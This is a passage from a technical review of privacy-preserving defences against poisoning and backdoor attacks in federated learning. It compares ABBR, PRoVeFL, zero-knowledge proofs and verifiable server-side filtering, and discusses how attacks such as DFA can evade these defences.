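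ABBR compresses the updates before comparing them. The servers agree on a random pattern of plus and minus signs, and each adds or subtracts its shares accordingly, without exchanging messages. Repeating this with different patterns reduces 11 million values to 2,332. With high probability, the squared distance between two compressed updates is within 10% of the original, after adjusting for a common scale factor. The servers use these distances only to decide which clients to exclude, then average the remaining clients' full-length updates.

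Without compression, a private version of the FLAME defence took 14,840 seconds (about four hours) per round for this model and 32 clients. The ABBR version took 133 seconds. Communication between the servers fell from about 17,200 gigabytes to 3.7. Zhang and colleagues report almost the same robustness as with the uncompressed rules. The privacy guarantee holds only if both servers follow the protocol and do not share what they receive.

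ABBR makes existing filters practical to run, but it does not make them better at recognising DFA. Ordinary multi-Krum, with full access to the weights, accepted 89% of DFA-G's updates on Fashion-MNIST, and there is no reason to expect a private version to do better. ABBR also shortens any accepted update that is longer than the median, which limits the effect of malicious updates the filter accepts. DFA's distance penalty keeps its updates short, so this step might often leave them unchanged.

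*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses encryption that allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Each client's update is divided among two or more servers, which can decrypt a result only if they all cooperate, so one honest server is enough to protect the updates. Comparing encrypted numbers is slow, so the servers multiply all the values by a secret random number and decrypt only the results. This lets them see which of two differences is larger without knowing either one. If the secret number is 40, the difference of 0.1 between the honest updates above becomes 4, and the difference of 5.2 between clients 1 and 3 becomes 208.

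Krum only has to put distances in order, and multiplying them all by the same secret number preserves that order. But it also preserves their ratios, so the servers can still tell which clients have similar updates. In a group of hospitals, that might suggest which ones have similar patients. PRoVeFL also adds a random value to each result, small enough to preserve the order, to stop a server and a malicious client from working out the secret number together.

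The system supports Krum, trimmed mean and FLTrust, but its overhead depends heavily on the rule. For a model with 100,000 parameters, 100 clients and two servers, Krum required 13.03 gigabytes of communication, trimmed mean 2.26 and FLTrust 0.26, compared with 0.005 for a simple check on the length of the updates. Kasyap and colleagues report large speed gains over two earlier systems, but they measured those gains using a simple limit on the size of the values, because one of the earlier systems does not support more complex rules.

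In the robustness test, accuracy was around 90% without an attack and fell only slightly when 40% of clients were malicious. One of the two attacks was a backdoor, and a successful backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that the filter stopped the other attack, which aims to reduce accuracy, but it is not evidence that the filter removed the backdoor.

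REFD would be harder to run privately than any of these rules. It evaluates a client by its model's predictions, so the servers would have to run each hidden model on the reference images. With ten clients and 1,000 images, they would make 10,000 private predictions per round, each involving the whole network. PDGAN's audit would be hard to run privately for the same reason.

Instead of filtering updates, another approach requires clients to prove something about them. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client show that an update obeys a rule without revealing the update. The rule might limit the update's length or require the client to have carried out a training step correctly. A length limit would reduce the effect of model replacement, in which the attacker multiplies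 the update, but a DFA update may be short enough to pass. A proof of correct training would not expose DFA or *PoisonGAN* attackers, who do train the model but use false data, unless it also covered where the images and labels came from.

Lesaignoux and colleagues instead address dishonest filtering by the server, which could exclude honest clients on purpose and claim that they looked suspicious. In their system, clients publish commitments, which fix their updates without revealing them. The server compares the direction of each update with that of the sum of all updates, excludes those below a threshold, and publishes a proof that it did this correctly. Outsiders learn neither the individual updates nor how many clients the server excluded, so an attacker cannot use that number to adjust later updates to meet the threshold. Accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under the tested attacks,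 and producing and checking a proof took minutes.

The system makes the filter accountable but does not protect clients from the server. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately left this out, saying that one article could not solve all three problems. Their server still receives every update in readable form, which is the access mGAN-AI needs.
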